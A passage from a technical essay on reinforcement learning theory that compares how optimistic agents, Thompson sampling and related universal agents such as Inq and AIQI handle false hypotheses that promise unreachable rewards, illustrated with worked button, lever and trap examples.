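An infinite class of hypotheses is not always a problem. For example, the class might contain one hypothesis for each $q$ between 0 and 1, under which every press of $b$ gives reward $q$. The optimist presses $b$ once, sees the reward, and rules out all but one hypothesis.

The eluder dimension measures this difference. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making (2023)* describes it as the number of times a new decision can surprise a learner who already predicts the results of its earlier decisions well. It is 1 for the fixed amounts but infinite for the hypotheses $D_k$, because the result of the seventh press does not determine the result of the fourteenth, and neither determines the result of the twenty-first.

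*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization (2013)* proves that this dimension limits the number of episodes in which an optimistic algorithm for episodic problems falls short of the optimum. Each episode either earns the best possible reward or lowers the dimension of the remaining class by one. The bound for environments built from laws also counts separate tests instead of hypotheses. Neither bound helps with the $D_k$, because each $D_k$ needs its own test.

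### Admitting hypotheses on a budget

Sunehag and Hutter keep the optimistic rule but apply it to a finite working class that grows over time. The designer orders all the hypotheses and chooses a budget $N(t)$ that grows without limit. The agent counts the steps at which its working hypotheses have disagreed, by more than a set tolerance, about the value of its own optimistic plan. It admits the next hypothesis whenever this count is below $N(t)$. Otherwise it first resolves the disagreements among its current hypotheses. The strongest part of their theorem also requires a rule that delays admission when more than $N(t)$ hypotheses have already entered.

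In the example, let the cap on admissions be $N(t) = \lfloor\sqrt{t}\rfloor$, and let the working class start with the truth and then admit $D_1$, $D_2$ and so on. By step 10,000 it has admitted at most 100 hypotheses, of which at most 99 are false. Each false hypothesis makes the agent press $b$ seven times, so the agent spends at most 693 steps on $b$.

| Step | Hypotheses admitted, at most | Presses of $b$, at most | Reward lost, at most | Reward lost by the plain optimist |
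|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 63 | 31.5 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 693 | 346.5 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 6,993 | 3,496.5 | 500,000 |

The share of wasted steps falls roughly as $7/\sqrt{t}$, from 7 per cent at step 10,000 to 0.7 per cent at step one million. The budget on disagreements is even stricter here. At every press of $b$, the truth and the current $D_k$ disagree about the plan, so each trial uses seven units of the budget. The agent admits $D_2$ at step 64, $D_3$ at step 225 and $D_{15}$ at step 9,801. By step 10,000 it has pressed $b$ only 105 times.

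The cap matters when the hypotheses come in a less convenient order. Suppose that $D_2$ to $D_{1000}$ come before $D_1$. Their rewards are too far off to attract the agent, so it presses $a$, and all its hypotheses agree about that plan. Without the cap, it admits a hypothesis at every step. At step 1,000 it admits $D_1$, which leads it to $D_2$, then to $D_3$, and so on through 7,000 presses in a row. By then it has wasted seven eighths of its steps. The budget blocks further admissions until about step 49 million, but a longer run of hypotheses with distant rewards could then cause the same problem again, so the average error need not go to zero. With the cap, the agent can't admit the thousandth false hypothesis until about step one million, when 7,000 presses are only 0.7 per cent of its steps.

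### What the theorems guarantee

The theorem for deterministic classes requires only that the truth be in a countable class. Sunehag and Hutter state it for $\gamma = 0$, where the number of errors is at most the number of disagreements plus a constant $C$, the time before the truth enters the working class. The agent also eventually admits every hypothesis. With the cap and a budget for which $N(t)/t$ goes to zero, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal.

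At $\gamma = 0$, the optimist would never press $b$ in our example, because the first press gives no reward under any hypothesis. For higher discount factors, Sunehag and Hutter explain that a new hypothesis can also waste steps by drawing the agent away from a plan before it yields its reward, even though nothing has contradicted it. Errors can therefore occur for about one effective horizon before each admission as well as before each contradiction. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of one hundredth of the maximum value, this allows about 92 errors for each new hypothesis, or about 9,200 for 100 hypotheses. The example wastes at most 693 steps.

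The theorem for noisy environments needs stronger assumptions. Every hypothesis must assign positive probability to every event that can actually happen, including events that concern the whole infinite future. For every history, some hypothesis in the class must also predict a value at least as high as the true optimum. Under these assumptions, the agent eventually admits every hypothesis, and all but finitely many of its errors occur when its hypotheses disagree.

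This does not show that errors become rare. Sunehag and Hutter point out that the agent may act almost perfectly for a long time and then admit a hypothesis that causes a long stretch of disagreement. The stretch is finite, but they have no bound on its length, so they can't choose a budget that is certain to bring the average error to zero. They consider it more promising for the agent to drop a noisy hypothesis after a fixed number of substantial disagreements, and to lower the tolerance each time it admits a new one. They left this for future work, and there seems to be no published proof for an optimistic agent of this kind.

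A fixed likelihood cutoff $z$ can't protect the truth from infinitely many false hypotheses, because the risk bound $z(N-1)$ grows without limit. But this part of the problem looks manageable. The agent could use the cutoff $\delta/(k(k+1))$ for the $k$-th false hypothesis, and these cutoffs add up to $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the thousandth cutoff is about $10^{-8}$. By the estimates for the noisy levers, the thousandth hypothesis would last only about four times as long as one with a cutoff of 0.01.

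### The order of admission as a prior

A hypothesis gets a full trial as soon as the agent has admitted it and it promises more reward than the rest. Its place in the order therefore serves much of the purpose that a prior weight serves for a Bayesian agent. With a cap of $\sqrt{t}$, the agent can't admit the hypothesis in place $m$ until about step $m^2$.

This delay protects the agent from false promises, but it applies to true ones too. Suppose $D_1$ is true. If it comes second, the agent finds the reward within its first dozen steps. If it comes thousandth, behind hypotheses that all lead the agent to press $a$, the agent does so for about a million steps and loses about 500,000 in reward. A slower budget reduces the errors after the true hypothesis has entered but makes it enter later. Sunehag and Hutter note that the agent could stop admitting hypotheses once it had the true one, but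 that it usually can't know when it does.

A bad order can delay good behaviour for an arbitrarily long time, but it is still less harmful than a bad prior can be for AIXI. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a poor policy forever, whereas the theorem for deterministic classes holds for any order.

The designer can set the order directly, for example by listing shorter programs first, although that again depends on the programming language. Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes*, propose a random process instead, modelled on how scientists come up with theories. It suggests a law $\tau$ with probability

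$$\Pr(\tau \text{ suggested}\mid h_t) = \Pr(\tau \text{ considered})\,\Pr(\tau \text{ true}\mid h_t).$$

The first factor favours simple laws, including those that are simple to describe in terms of earlier suggestions. The second favours laws that fit the evidence, according to an underlying prior over all laws.

In our example, the two factors have opposite effects. Once the process has suggested $D_1$, $D_2$ needs only a very short description, since only one number changes. The same is true of each later hypothesis. If the first factor alone determined the suggestions, new false promises would keep arriving at a steady rate and take up a fixed share of the agent's life.

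The second factor makes them rarer. Suppose that the underlying prior gives the truth a weight of 1/2 and $D_k$ a weight of $2^{-(k+1)}$, and that the process draws one hypothesis per step by its posterior probability alone. Once the agent has refuted $D_1$ to $D_{k-1}$, each draw has probability $1/(2^k+2)$ of producing the next false promise, $D_k$. By step 10,000, the agent will have spent roughly 80 presses on about a dozen false promises. It still acts optimistically on whatever hypotheses it has admitted, but the evidence now makes new false promises arrive more slowly.

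Someone who controls the order of the list can therefore use it to control the agent. By placing a false hypothesis near the front, they can get it tried early without making it probable. Under the random process, they would also have to make it look simple or plausible.

### Why no deterministic agent can stop erring

The repaired optimist in our example keeps running trials forever, and at the first press of each trial its value is $0.5\times(1-0.9^7) \approx 0.26$ below the optimum. It is weakly but not strongly optimal.

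No deterministic policy can do better in this respect, even in this small class. If such a policy presses $b$ infinitely often in the true environment, it loses at least 0.05 in value each time. If it presses $b$ only $n$ times, it would get the same results and make the same choices in an environment where the first $D_k$ with $7k > n$ is true. There it would end up getting 0.5 forever, although at least 0.53 is available.

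The same point holds for all deterministic computable environments, by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, described in the first section. The optimist in our example does badly because it keeps testing false promises, whereas the policy in their proof has stopped testing and misses out on a promise that is true.

Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no computable deterministic policy can be even weakly optimal in that class. For any such policy, there is an environment that calculates the policy's next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. The policy always gets 0 there, although the best possible value is always 1. The result does not cover the optimist with a budget, but only because no computer can produce the list it would need, which contains all computable environments and nothing else.

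They do describe a weakly optimal agent for geometric discounting. It follows the first hypothesis on an ordered list that fits the history, however much reward that hypothesis predicts. An endless supply of false promises can't mislead it forever, because only finitely many hypotheses come before the true one and the agent never moves past the true one. But the agent might settle on an earlier hypothesis that predicts too little reward, so it also explores at random. At each step $t$, it starts a burst of about $\log t$ exploratory steps with probability $1/t$. By step 10,000 it has explored for only about 50 steps on average.

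Under some other discount functions, even weak optimality is impossible. If step $t$ has weight $1/(t(t+1))$, the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. A trial that covers this horizon therefore takes up a fixed fraction of the agent's age, so making trials rarer doesn't bring the average error to zero.

### Exploring at unpredictable times

A randomized policy can avoid the dilemma in our example. At step $t$, the agent presses $b$ with probability $1/t$ until $b$ first pays, and presses $a$ otherwise. With probability 1, it presses $b$ as often as any $D_k$ requires, so it finds the reward if there is one. But the chance that it presses $b$ within the next 44 steps shrinks to about $44/t$, so its expected loss goes to zero. The policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal, but it learns very slowly. The expected number of presses of $b$ reaches 7 at about step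 616 and 14 only at about step 675,000.

Separate random presses would not find a reward that requires seven presses in a row, because the chance of such a run falls as $t^{-7}$. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, solve this problem with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq normally acts as a Bayes-optimal agent, but it sometimes takes a step of an "expedition", a plan of $m$ steps chosen to teach it as much as possible about which environment it is in. It takes each step of a given expedition with probability

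$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, I\right\},$$

where $I$ is the information it expected to gain when that expedition began and $\eta$ is a constant. Exploration therefore depends on how much there is left to learn, whereas in the simple policy it depended only on the time.

The proof relies on the finite entropy of Inq's prior, which limits how much Inq can learn about the environment. If expeditions stayed informative, Inq would keep completing them and eventually exceed this limit. The expected information gain from every expedition must therefore go to zero, and so must the probability of exploring. Inq can then predict the results of every plan over any fixed number of steps, including plans it rarely follows, and choose a nearly optimal one. This holds with probability 1 in every computable environment, including noisy ones, as long as the agent's effective horizon stays bounded.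 Leike and colleagues' earlier result for Thompson sampling gives only optimality in mean for such classes of environments.

Inq has to choose each of the $m$ steps of an expedition anew, because an agent locked into long expeditions would repeatedly suffer large drops in value. Long expeditions are therefore extremely rare. For seven steps the probability is at most $1/392$ per step, so the chance of completing a particular seven-step expedition through these choices alone is below $10^{-18}$. The guarantee does not limit how long Inq takes to behave well. Inq is also incomputable, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent could achieve the same guarantee with an unbounded horizon.

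In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove a slightly weaker guarantee for an agent that has no model of its environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the return that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but it acts at random with a fixed probability $\tau$. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, its settings can be chosen so that its value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, provided that its class of predictors includes the correct one for its own behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that no deterministic policy can guarantee this for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. But AIQI never explores less than its fixed rate, so with our two buttons it would press $b$ at a rate of at least $\tau/2$ forever and lose at least $\tau/4$ in reward per step on average.

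## The same false promises given to an agent that uses Thompson sampling

Inq and AIQI add random exploration to an agent that otherwise does what it considers best. Thompson sampling doesn't need this addition, because the agent already picks the hypothesis it acts on at random. It can follow any hypothesis that still has weight, including all the false promises that kept the optimist at the unrewarded button. But it rarely follows improbable hypotheses, which makes a large difference in an infinite class.

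### What the theorem guarantees

In the algorithm of Leike and colleagues, the agent follows each hypothesis it draws for $H(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. The tolerance $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks towards zero, so the plans get longer over time. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, a plan that starts at step 100 lasts 44 steps, and one that starts at step 10,000 lasts 88.

They prove that this agent's policy, $\pi_T$, is optimal in mean in every countable class that contains the true environment. The environments may be noisy and contain traps, and the discount function can be any with finite total weight. The optimist with a growing list has no comparable guarantee in noisy environments. But the theorem gives no limit on how long learning takes, and Leike and colleagues think such a limit is probably impossible for classes this large. They also leave open whether the agent is weakly optimal.

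Leike explains informally why Thompson sampling works. Some hypotheses lead to policies that are nearly optimal in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. If a hypothesis predicts too much reward, the agent discovers this by following it and getting less than predicted. Hypotheses that predict too little are harder to expose, since the agent may follow one and get exactly the poor reward it predicted. However, the true hypothesis keeps some weight, so the agent sometimes draws good hypotheses too. It then gets more reward than the pessimistic ones predicted, and they lose weight.

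### Why surviving hypotheses can't promise too much

This explanation is fairly easy to turn into a proof for deterministic environments. In noisy environments, low reward may be bad luck, so Leike and colleagues use a different, three-step argument.

The first step is to show that the posterior weights converge. Under the mixture $\xi$, the expected weight of a hypothesis after the next observation equals its current weight, so the weights are martingales and converge. The weight of the true hypothesis does not converge to zero. Eventually, a finite set of hypotheses holds nearly all the weight, and their weights hardly change.

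The second step uses merging, as Optimistic AIXI did. Write $D(\nu,\rho\mid\pi)$ for the largest difference between the probabilities that $\nu$ and $\rho$ give to any event when the agent follows $\pi$. Leike and colleagues prove that the weighted average

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h_t)\,D(\nu,\xi\mid\pi_T)$$

goes to zero in mean. Hypotheses that keep their weight thus come to agree with one another, and with the truth, about what will happen if the agent goes on using Thompson sampling.

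But the agent doesn't follow an average of all plans. It follows the plan of the one hypothesis it has drawn, and the third step shows that the agreement extends to that plan. Suppose every hypothesis in the finite set keeps a weight of at least $w_{\min}$. The agent then draws any given one of them twice in a row with a probability of at least $w_{\min}^2$. (The proof needs two draws because an agent halfway through one plan has to look ahead into the next.) If two environments disagreed about the results of a plan, they would also disagree about the results of Thompson sampling, by at least $w_{\min}^2$ times as much. For the truth $\mu$, a drawn hypothesis $\rho$ and the best policy $\pi_\nu^*$ of any hypothesis $\nu$ in the set,

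$$D(\mu,\rho\mid\pi_\nu^*) \le \frac{D(\mu,\rho\mid\pi_T)}{w_{\min}^2}.$$

The right-hand side becomes small, so $\mu$ and $\rho$ assign nearly the same value to the best policy for $\rho$, and also to the best policy for $\mu$. If these values differ by at most $\eta$, then

$$V_\mu^{\pi_\rho^*} \ge V_\rho^* - \eta \ge V_\rho^{\pi_\mu^*} - \eta \ge V_\mu^* - 2\eta .$$

The first inequality also limits false promises. No policy earns more than $V_\mu^*$ in the true environment, so the drawn hypothesis promises at most $\eta$ more than the agent could get there.

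All this holds only with high probability, because the agent may still draw a hypothesis from outside the finite set. Those hypotheses can predict any reward, but their total weight is small. An optimistic agent ignores weights, so it needs all its remaining hypotheses to become accurate at the same time, which may never happen in an infinite class.

### Mistakes that never stop

Even a small remaining weight can cause mistakes forever. Leike and colleagues show this with an environment with two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Taking $\beta$ gives a reward of 0.5, and taking $\alpha$ begins a detour that gives no reward. In the true environment, the detour is always a waste of time. The class also contains a false hypothesis $\nu_k$ for every positive integer $k$. Under $\nu_k$, the detour works the same way until step $k$, but afterwards taking $\alpha$ twice makes a higher reward reachable.

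No observation before step $k$ can refute $\nu_k$. However many detours have failed, some hypotheses still say that the reward becomes available later, and the agent eventually draws one of them. After the first $\alpha$, its best option is to turn back, which is worth $\gamma/2$. Instead it follows its plan and takes $\alpha$ again, which is worth at most $\gamma^2/2$. Its value at that moment is therefore at least $(\gamma-\gamma^2)/2$ below the optimum, or 0.045 at $\gamma = 0.9$. With probability 1 this happens infinitely often, so Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal.

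How often the agent makes mistakes depends on the prior. Suppose the truth has weight $1/2$ and $\nu_k$ has weight $2^{-(k+1)}$. If the agent takes a detour at about step 20, it refutes the first 20 false hypotheses and leaves the rest with a combined posterior weight of about one in a million. The next detour then comes about a million draws later on average. An optimistic agent with the same hypothesis class would set out again every time it got back, because by then the reward would have become available under another hypothesis.

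### The two buttons again

The optimistic agent in the previous section pressed button $b$ forever, although $b$ never pays and button $a$ gives 0.5 at every press. Under each false hypothesis $D_k$, $b$ starts to pay at its $7k$-th press. An agent that uses Thompson sampling now gets the same hypotheses, with a prior weight of $1/2$ on the truth and $2^{-(k+1)}$ on $D_k$. To keep the calculation simple, it draws a new hypothesis every seven steps.

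At any draw, only one false hypothesis can make the agent press $b$. Once the agent has refuted $D_1$ to $D_m$, this is $D_{m+1}$, since the rewards under all later hypotheses are still too far off. The probability of drawing it is

$$\frac{2^{-(m+2)}}{\tfrac12 + 2^{-(m+1)}} = \frac{1}{2^{m+1}+2}.$$

This is one quarter at the first draw, one sixth after one refutation, and 1 in 1,026 after nine. Each refutation roughly doubles the average wait for the next.

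| False promises refuted | Draws needed, on average | Steps needed, on average | Steps spent on $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 28 | 7 |
| 5 | 72 | 504 | 35 |
| 10 | 2,066 | 14,462 | 70 |
| 15 | 65,564 | 458,948 | 105 |
| 20 | 2,097,190 | 14,680,330 | 140 |

By the time a Thompson sampling agent has refuted ten false promises, it has chosen $b$ on 70 of about 14,500 steps and lost 35 in reward. The optimist chooses $b$ on all of those steps and loses about 7,200. If we discount with $\gamma = 0.9$ from the start, the expected loss is about 0.12 for Thompson sampling and 0.5 for the optimist. The gap is narrower because discounting gives most weight to the first few draws, when the false promises still have a good chance of being drawn.

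Letting the agent draw every seven steps makes little difference. Suppose instead that it follows each plan for 29 steps, even when the plan fails. Each time it draws a false promise, it then presses $b$ 29 times but refutes four hypotheses. Three of these draws refute the first twelve hypotheses and take about 16,000 steps on average, including 87 presses of $b$.

The prior has a larger effect. If the weight of $D_k$ is $\frac{1}{2k(k+1)}$, which shrinks much more slowly, the chance of drawing the next false promise after $m$ refutations is $1/(m+2)^2$. With draws every seven steps, the agent refutes about 74 false promises in a million steps, compared with 16 under the first prior, but it spends only about 520 of those steps on $b$. As with the Bayesian agent, no prior that gives the truth positive weight can keep this agent at $b$ forever.

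Leike and colleagues expect that an agent that drew a new hypothesis at every step could be strongly optimal, under strong assumptions about discounting, and in the example with the buttons it would be. The agent would still need 14,462 steps on average for ten refutations and would press $b$ 70 times. But its presses would be scattered at random, and the chance of any press within the next 29 steps would go to zero. This works because presses of $b$ need not be consecutive. If a reward required seven consecutive presses, the agent would have to draw the right hypothesis seven times in a row. After nine refutations, the chance of that is about $10^{-21}$, so the agent would almost never test a true promise of this kind.

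### Influence in proportion to weight

*On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues) describes Thompson sampling as an average over each environment's best policy, weighted by posterior probability. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 therefore determines one plan in a thousand, however much reward it promises.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, study this dependence for levers with random rewards. Their proofs use the fact that the reciprocal of the truth's posterior weight is a martingale, so the expected posterior weight of the truth never falls below its prior weight. If all false hypotheses together start with a weight of 0.01, the overall probability that the agent picks a false one at any given draw is at most 1 per cent, a limit that does not apply to an optimistic agent.

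One of Liu and Li's examples is an overpromising hypothesis. The first lever pays half the time, as both hypotheses predict. The second pays with probability $\frac12-\Delta$, but the false hypothesis puts this at $\frac12+\Delta$. Let $q$ be the prior weight of the false hypothesis. For a suitable $\Delta$, Thompson sampling with a new draw at every step loses at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{qT}}{10\sqrt2}$$

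in reward over $T$ steps. When $q$ is small and the likelihoods under the two hypotheses are not too far apart, the loss is also never more than a constant times $\sqrt{qT}$.

With $q = 0.01$ and $T = 10{,}000$, their $\Delta$ is about 0.035, and the agent loses at least 0.7. The agent pulls the second lever with an average probability of at most 0.01 per step, so on average it makes at most 100 such pulls and loses at most 3.5. An optimist with the likelihood cutoff $z = 0.01$ pulls the second lever about 470 times and loses about 16, even without counting the small risk that it drops the true hypothesis. If we reduce $q$ to 0.0001 and keep everything else the same, Thompson sampling pulls the second lever at most once on average, while the optimist still pulls it about 470 times.

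An optimist does especially badly compared with Thompson sampling when the promised reward depends on many uncertain quantities. Suppose a tour leads past 100 doors, each of which independently gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, while staying at home for the same number of steps gives 0.7 per step. The optimist acts on the hypothesis that all 100 doors give a reward of 1, which has probability $2^{-100}$, and sets out on a tour that will probably yield about 0.5 per step. Thompson sampling sets out only if it draws a hypothesis under which more than 70 doors give a reward of 1, which has a chance of about one in 60,000.

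Leike and colleagues mention a similar result by Osband and Van Roy, who showed that Thompson sampling is better than optimism in certain Markov decision processes because of the shape of the set of plausible hypotheses. They add that the fault may lie in how designers usually calculate this set rather than in optimism itself. The example of the doors supports this view. If the optimist considered only hypotheses under which at most 65 doors pay, it would stay at home too, and would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of excluding the truth.

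A designer can weaken all false promises at once by adding the mixture $\xi$ to the class of hypotheses. Leike and colleagues point out that the posterior weight of $\xi$ always equals its prior weight, so if the prior weight is 0.99, the agent acts like a Bayes-optimal agent at 99 per cent of its draws. With the two buttons, a Bayes-optimal agent never presses $b$, because a trial is worth only about 0.31 even at the start. Ten refutations would then take about 207,000 draws instead of 2,066. The guarantee of optimality in mean remains, but the agent would also take a hundred times longer to find a real reward.

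### When a low weight protects less

A false promise with a high weight misleads both agents. Suppose the truth about the two buttons has a prior weight of one in a million, and the false hypotheses share the rest in the same proportions as before. Thompson sampling then draws the next false promise about half the time until it has refuted some 20 of them. On average, it chooses $b$ in 140 of its first 294 steps, and the truth begins to dominate only after that. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) mentions worst-case results in which Thompson sampling's sensitivity to a wrong prior grows with the square of the time horizon. It explains that the hardest of these problems can put less and less prior weight on the truth.

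A low weight also protects the agent for only a limited time. Suppose that an untested false hypothesis has a posterior weight of 0.001 and otherwise predicts exactly what the truth does. Nothing the agent experiences can lower the weight of the hypothesis relative to the truth until the agent tests it. The probability of drawing it at least once in $n$ draws is

$$1 - 0.999^{\,n},$$

which is 63 per cent for 1,000 draws and 99.3 per cent for 5,000. With 29 steps per draw, these take 29,000 and 145,000 steps. The weight therefore affects when the agent acts on this false promise, but not whether it ever does.

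The hypothesis can even gain weight as the agent learns about other things. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.01 and the one with the untested false promise starts with 0.001. If experience rules out every other hypothesis, these two share all the weight, still in a ratio of 10 to 1, so the agent draws the false one one time in eleven.

If the promise is true, an agent loses reward mainly by acting on it late. In the two-lever example from the first section, if "rich" is true but has a probability of only 0.001, the optimist pulls the right lever at the first step and loses nothing. Thompson sampling first spends about 29,000 steps on the left lever, on average, and loses 14,500 in undiscounted reward. Liu and Li also describe a noisy case, where the true hypothesis has a low prior weight $p$ and one lever is better under it than it would otherwise seem. Over $T$ steps,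 Thompson sampling can lose reward on the order of $\sqrt{T/p}$, which increases as $p$ gets smaller. An optimist starts with the better lever whatever $p$ is, and leaves it only if an unlucky run of results makes it discard the true hypothesis.

### An optimist that ignores improbable hypotheses

If the optimist also uses posterior weights, it can become the less likely of the two agents to test a false promise. Suppose it ignores every hypothesis whose weight is less than 1 per cent of the highest weight in the class, and chooses the most promising of the rest. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.999 and the hypothesis with the untested promise has a weight of 0.001, this optimist never tests the promise, because its experience leaves the ratio of the two weights at about one in a thousand. Thompson sampling eventually tests the same promise with probability 1.

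With the cutoff, the optimist also eventually stops pressing button $b$. The weight of $D_k$ is $2^{-k}$ times that of the truth, which is about 1.6 per cent for $D_6$ and 0.8 per cent for $D_7$. The optimist therefore tests only the first six false promises. It presses $b$ 42 times, loses 21 in reward and then presses $a$ forever. Thompson sampling takes about 970 steps on average to refute the same six, and then continues with the seventh. In the long run it loses more than this optimist, although the difference grows very slowly.

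Because of the cutoff, the optimistic agent can miss a reward forever. If $D_7$ is true, it stops after 42 presses, seven short of the press that would start the better reward. From then on it gets 0.5 less undiscounted reward per step than it could. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is only about 0.03 below the best attainable, because it would have to wait for the better reward. Thompson sampling finds that reward after about 1,900 steps on average.

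Whether the cutoff is worth this risk depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose a designer trusts the probability of 0.001 for "rich" at the two levers. The agent loses 0.5 by testing the right lever if "rich" is false, and loses 0.5 at every step by ignoring it if "rich" is true. Without discounting, the test is worthwhile if the agent will act for more than about 1,000 steps. With discounting, the threshold from the first section, $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, must be below 0.001, so $\gamma$ must be above about 0.999. A cutoff of 1 per cent roughly suits an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$, if a single pull is enough to show whether "rich" is true. For a more patient agent, the same cutoff rules out tests that are worth making.

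This optimist also lacks the protection that Sunehag and Hutter's likelihood cutoff gives the true hypothesis. Their rule compares how well hypotheses have predicted so far, so all hypotheses start out equal, and the true one is unlikely ever to predict much worse than the best. A cutoff on posterior weight can exclude the true hypothesis before the agent has observed anything, if the designer gave it a low prior weight.

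### Many promises, each improbable

In all these examples, the true hypothesis has substantial weight. Leike and colleagues describe a case where the weight is spread evenly across the hypotheses. There are $n+1$ levers. The first always pays slightly less than 1, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. There are $n$ equally probable hypotheses, one for each lever that could be the one that pays 1.

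If $n = 100$, the first lever gives a reward of 0.99 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever forever, because searching would lose far more reward than the extra 0.01 per pull would gain. Thompson sampling never pulls the first lever, since it isn't the best lever under any hypothesis. It tries about 50 wrong levers on average before it finds the best one. Over 100 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 1 compared with an agent that knows the best lever, whereas Thompson sampling loses about 50 if it pulls each wrong lever it tries only once. If it follows each plan for 29 steps, the search takes about 1,440 steps.

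The optimist searches too, because every hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 and the first lever gives only 0.99. It tries the levers in the order of its list and deletes each hypothesis after one pull without reward. If the list is in random order, it also tries about 50 wrong levers, but it finishes in about 50 steps. It loses about 49 in reward during the search and then gets 0.01 more per step than the Bayes-optimal agent. Without discounting, it makes up its loss in about 4,900 further steps, while Thompson sampling with 29-step plans needs about 142,000.

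None of these hypotheses is overpromising as defined in the first section, because a policy that earns 1 at every step exists. They are wrong only about which lever it uses. To turn them into false promises, suppose that none of the 100 doubtful levers pays. Let the truth have a weight of $1/2$ and each false hypothesis a weight of $1/200$. Each false hypothesis is improbable, but together they have half the weight, so Thompson sampling acts on one of them at half of its early draws. It takes about 619 draws on average to test all 100 levers, while the optimist tests them all in its first 100 steps.

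The optimist loses 99 in reward here, and Thompson sampling with 29-step plans loses about 2,900. Thompson sampling eventually tests every false promise despite its low weight, and it loses more on each test because it doesn't abandon a plan that has failed. If it did, or if it drew a new hypothesis at every step, it would also lose 99, but later than the optimist. The class with the buttons differs because it is infinite and the weights of its false promises soon become tiny. Thompson sampling has therefore tested only a few of them by any given time, while the optimist tests the next one as soon as it has refuted the last.

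### What others have claimed

No paper or forum post seems to directly compare how false promises affect the two agents, but a few works make related claims. *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, a forum post, compares Thompson sampling with an agent like AIXI, which maximises expected reward, and with a "plurality" rule, which takes the action most likely to be the best. It argues that if the true hypothesis has some weight, the probability that Thompson sampling takes the right action should approach 1, but that the other two rules can fail if another hypothesis is almost true.

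The Bayesian agent at the two levers fails in this way when "rich" is true but improbable. That failure involves a false hypothesis that predicts too little reward, and an optimist is also well protected against such hypotheses. We can't conclude from it which of the two agents is safer from false hypotheses that predict too much.

*Musings on Exploration*, another forum post, considers an opponent that can tell when an agent is exploring. In its example, a troll blows up a bridge whenever the agent crosses it to explore. The agent then learns that crossing is dangerous, although an ordinary crossing would have been safe. According to the post, the troll can also target agents that add a bonus for useful information, by reacting whenever the bonus is large. The post concludes that Thompson sampling seems to be the only strategy that involves no exploration an opponent can target. This danger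 differs from that of a false promise because the environment responds to the agent's reasons for acting, whereas the false hypotheses about button $b$ are fixed in advance and capture an agent only through what they predict.

Leike and colleagues report an objection by Lattimore and Szepesvári to both optimism and Thompson sampling. In some problems, the best way to learn is to take an action that is certainly not the most rewarding one. An optimistic agent never takes such an action, and an agent that uses Thompson sampling hardly ever does, because it follows plans that would be best if some hypothesis were true. For example, neither method gives an agent a reason to read the notice on the wall that shows the number of the good lever.

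## A promise that can be tested only once

In all the examples so far, an agent that tested a false promise could then go back to a lever or button it already knew. It lost some reward in the test but could use what it had learned. If the tested action leads into a trap, the result still refutes the hypothesis, but the agent has no good options left and so can't benefit from knowing this.

### Heaven and hell

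Sunehag and Hutter repeat an example of Hutter's with two actions and two possible environments. In one environment, the first action takes the agent to heaven, where it gets the maximum reward forever, and the second takes it to hell, where it gets the minimum forever. In the other environment, the effects of the two actions are reversed. The agent gets no evidence of which environment it is in until it acts, and by then it can no longer change the outcome.

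If an agent takes the first action with probability $p$, its value is $p$ in one environment and $1-p$ in the other. In at least one of them, its value is therefore at most 0.5, although 1 was attainable. The optimal value is 1 under both hypotheses, so an optimistic agent follows whichever comes first on its list. With equal weights, Thompson sampling chooses each action with probability 0.5, and the Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent between them.

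*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. Regret is the reward the best policy would have collected from the beginning, minus the reward the agent collected. It is sublinear if the average loss per step goes to zero. In the example, one action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a state that gives 0 forever. The agent can't know which is which, and if it starts with the wrong one, it loses 1 at every step.

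According to Kosoy, most proofs avoid this problem either by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing the agent's life into episodes. Those that use episodes either assume that the environment resets after each one or compare the agent only with the best policy from the state it is in when the episode begins. Under that comparison, a trap that the agent entered in an earlier episode no longer counts against it.

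Asymptotic optimality has the same weakness, as we saw in the first section. By that standard, an optimist that chooses hell makes only one error, at the first step.

### Three agents and a trap

Suppose that a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 every time, and that the agent has never tried the only other action. The untried action is a trap, and after one use every reward is 0. The true hypothesis has a weight of 0.999, while a false one with a weight of 0.001 predicts that the untried action gives a reward of 1 forever.

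The plain optimist takes the untried action at the first step because 1 is more than 0.5. It gets no reward and deletes the false hypothesis, but it loses 0.5 per step from then on.

Thompson sampling takes the safe action until it draws the false hypothesis. As with the untested promise in the previous section, this happens with probability 1, after about 29,000 steps on average. By then the agent has earned about 14,500 in reward, while the optimist has earned nothing. In the long run, however, both lose 0.5 per step.

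For the Bayes-optimal agent, the safe action is worth 0.5 and the untried action is worth $w \times 1 + (1-w)\times 0 = w$, where $w$ is the weight of the false hypothesis. If $w$ starts below 0.5, the agent takes the safe action, which never changes $w$, so it never tries the other one. This threshold is 0.5 at every discount factor. In the two-lever example from the first section, where the agent could go back after a failed trial, the threshold was only 1/11 and fell as the agent became more patient.

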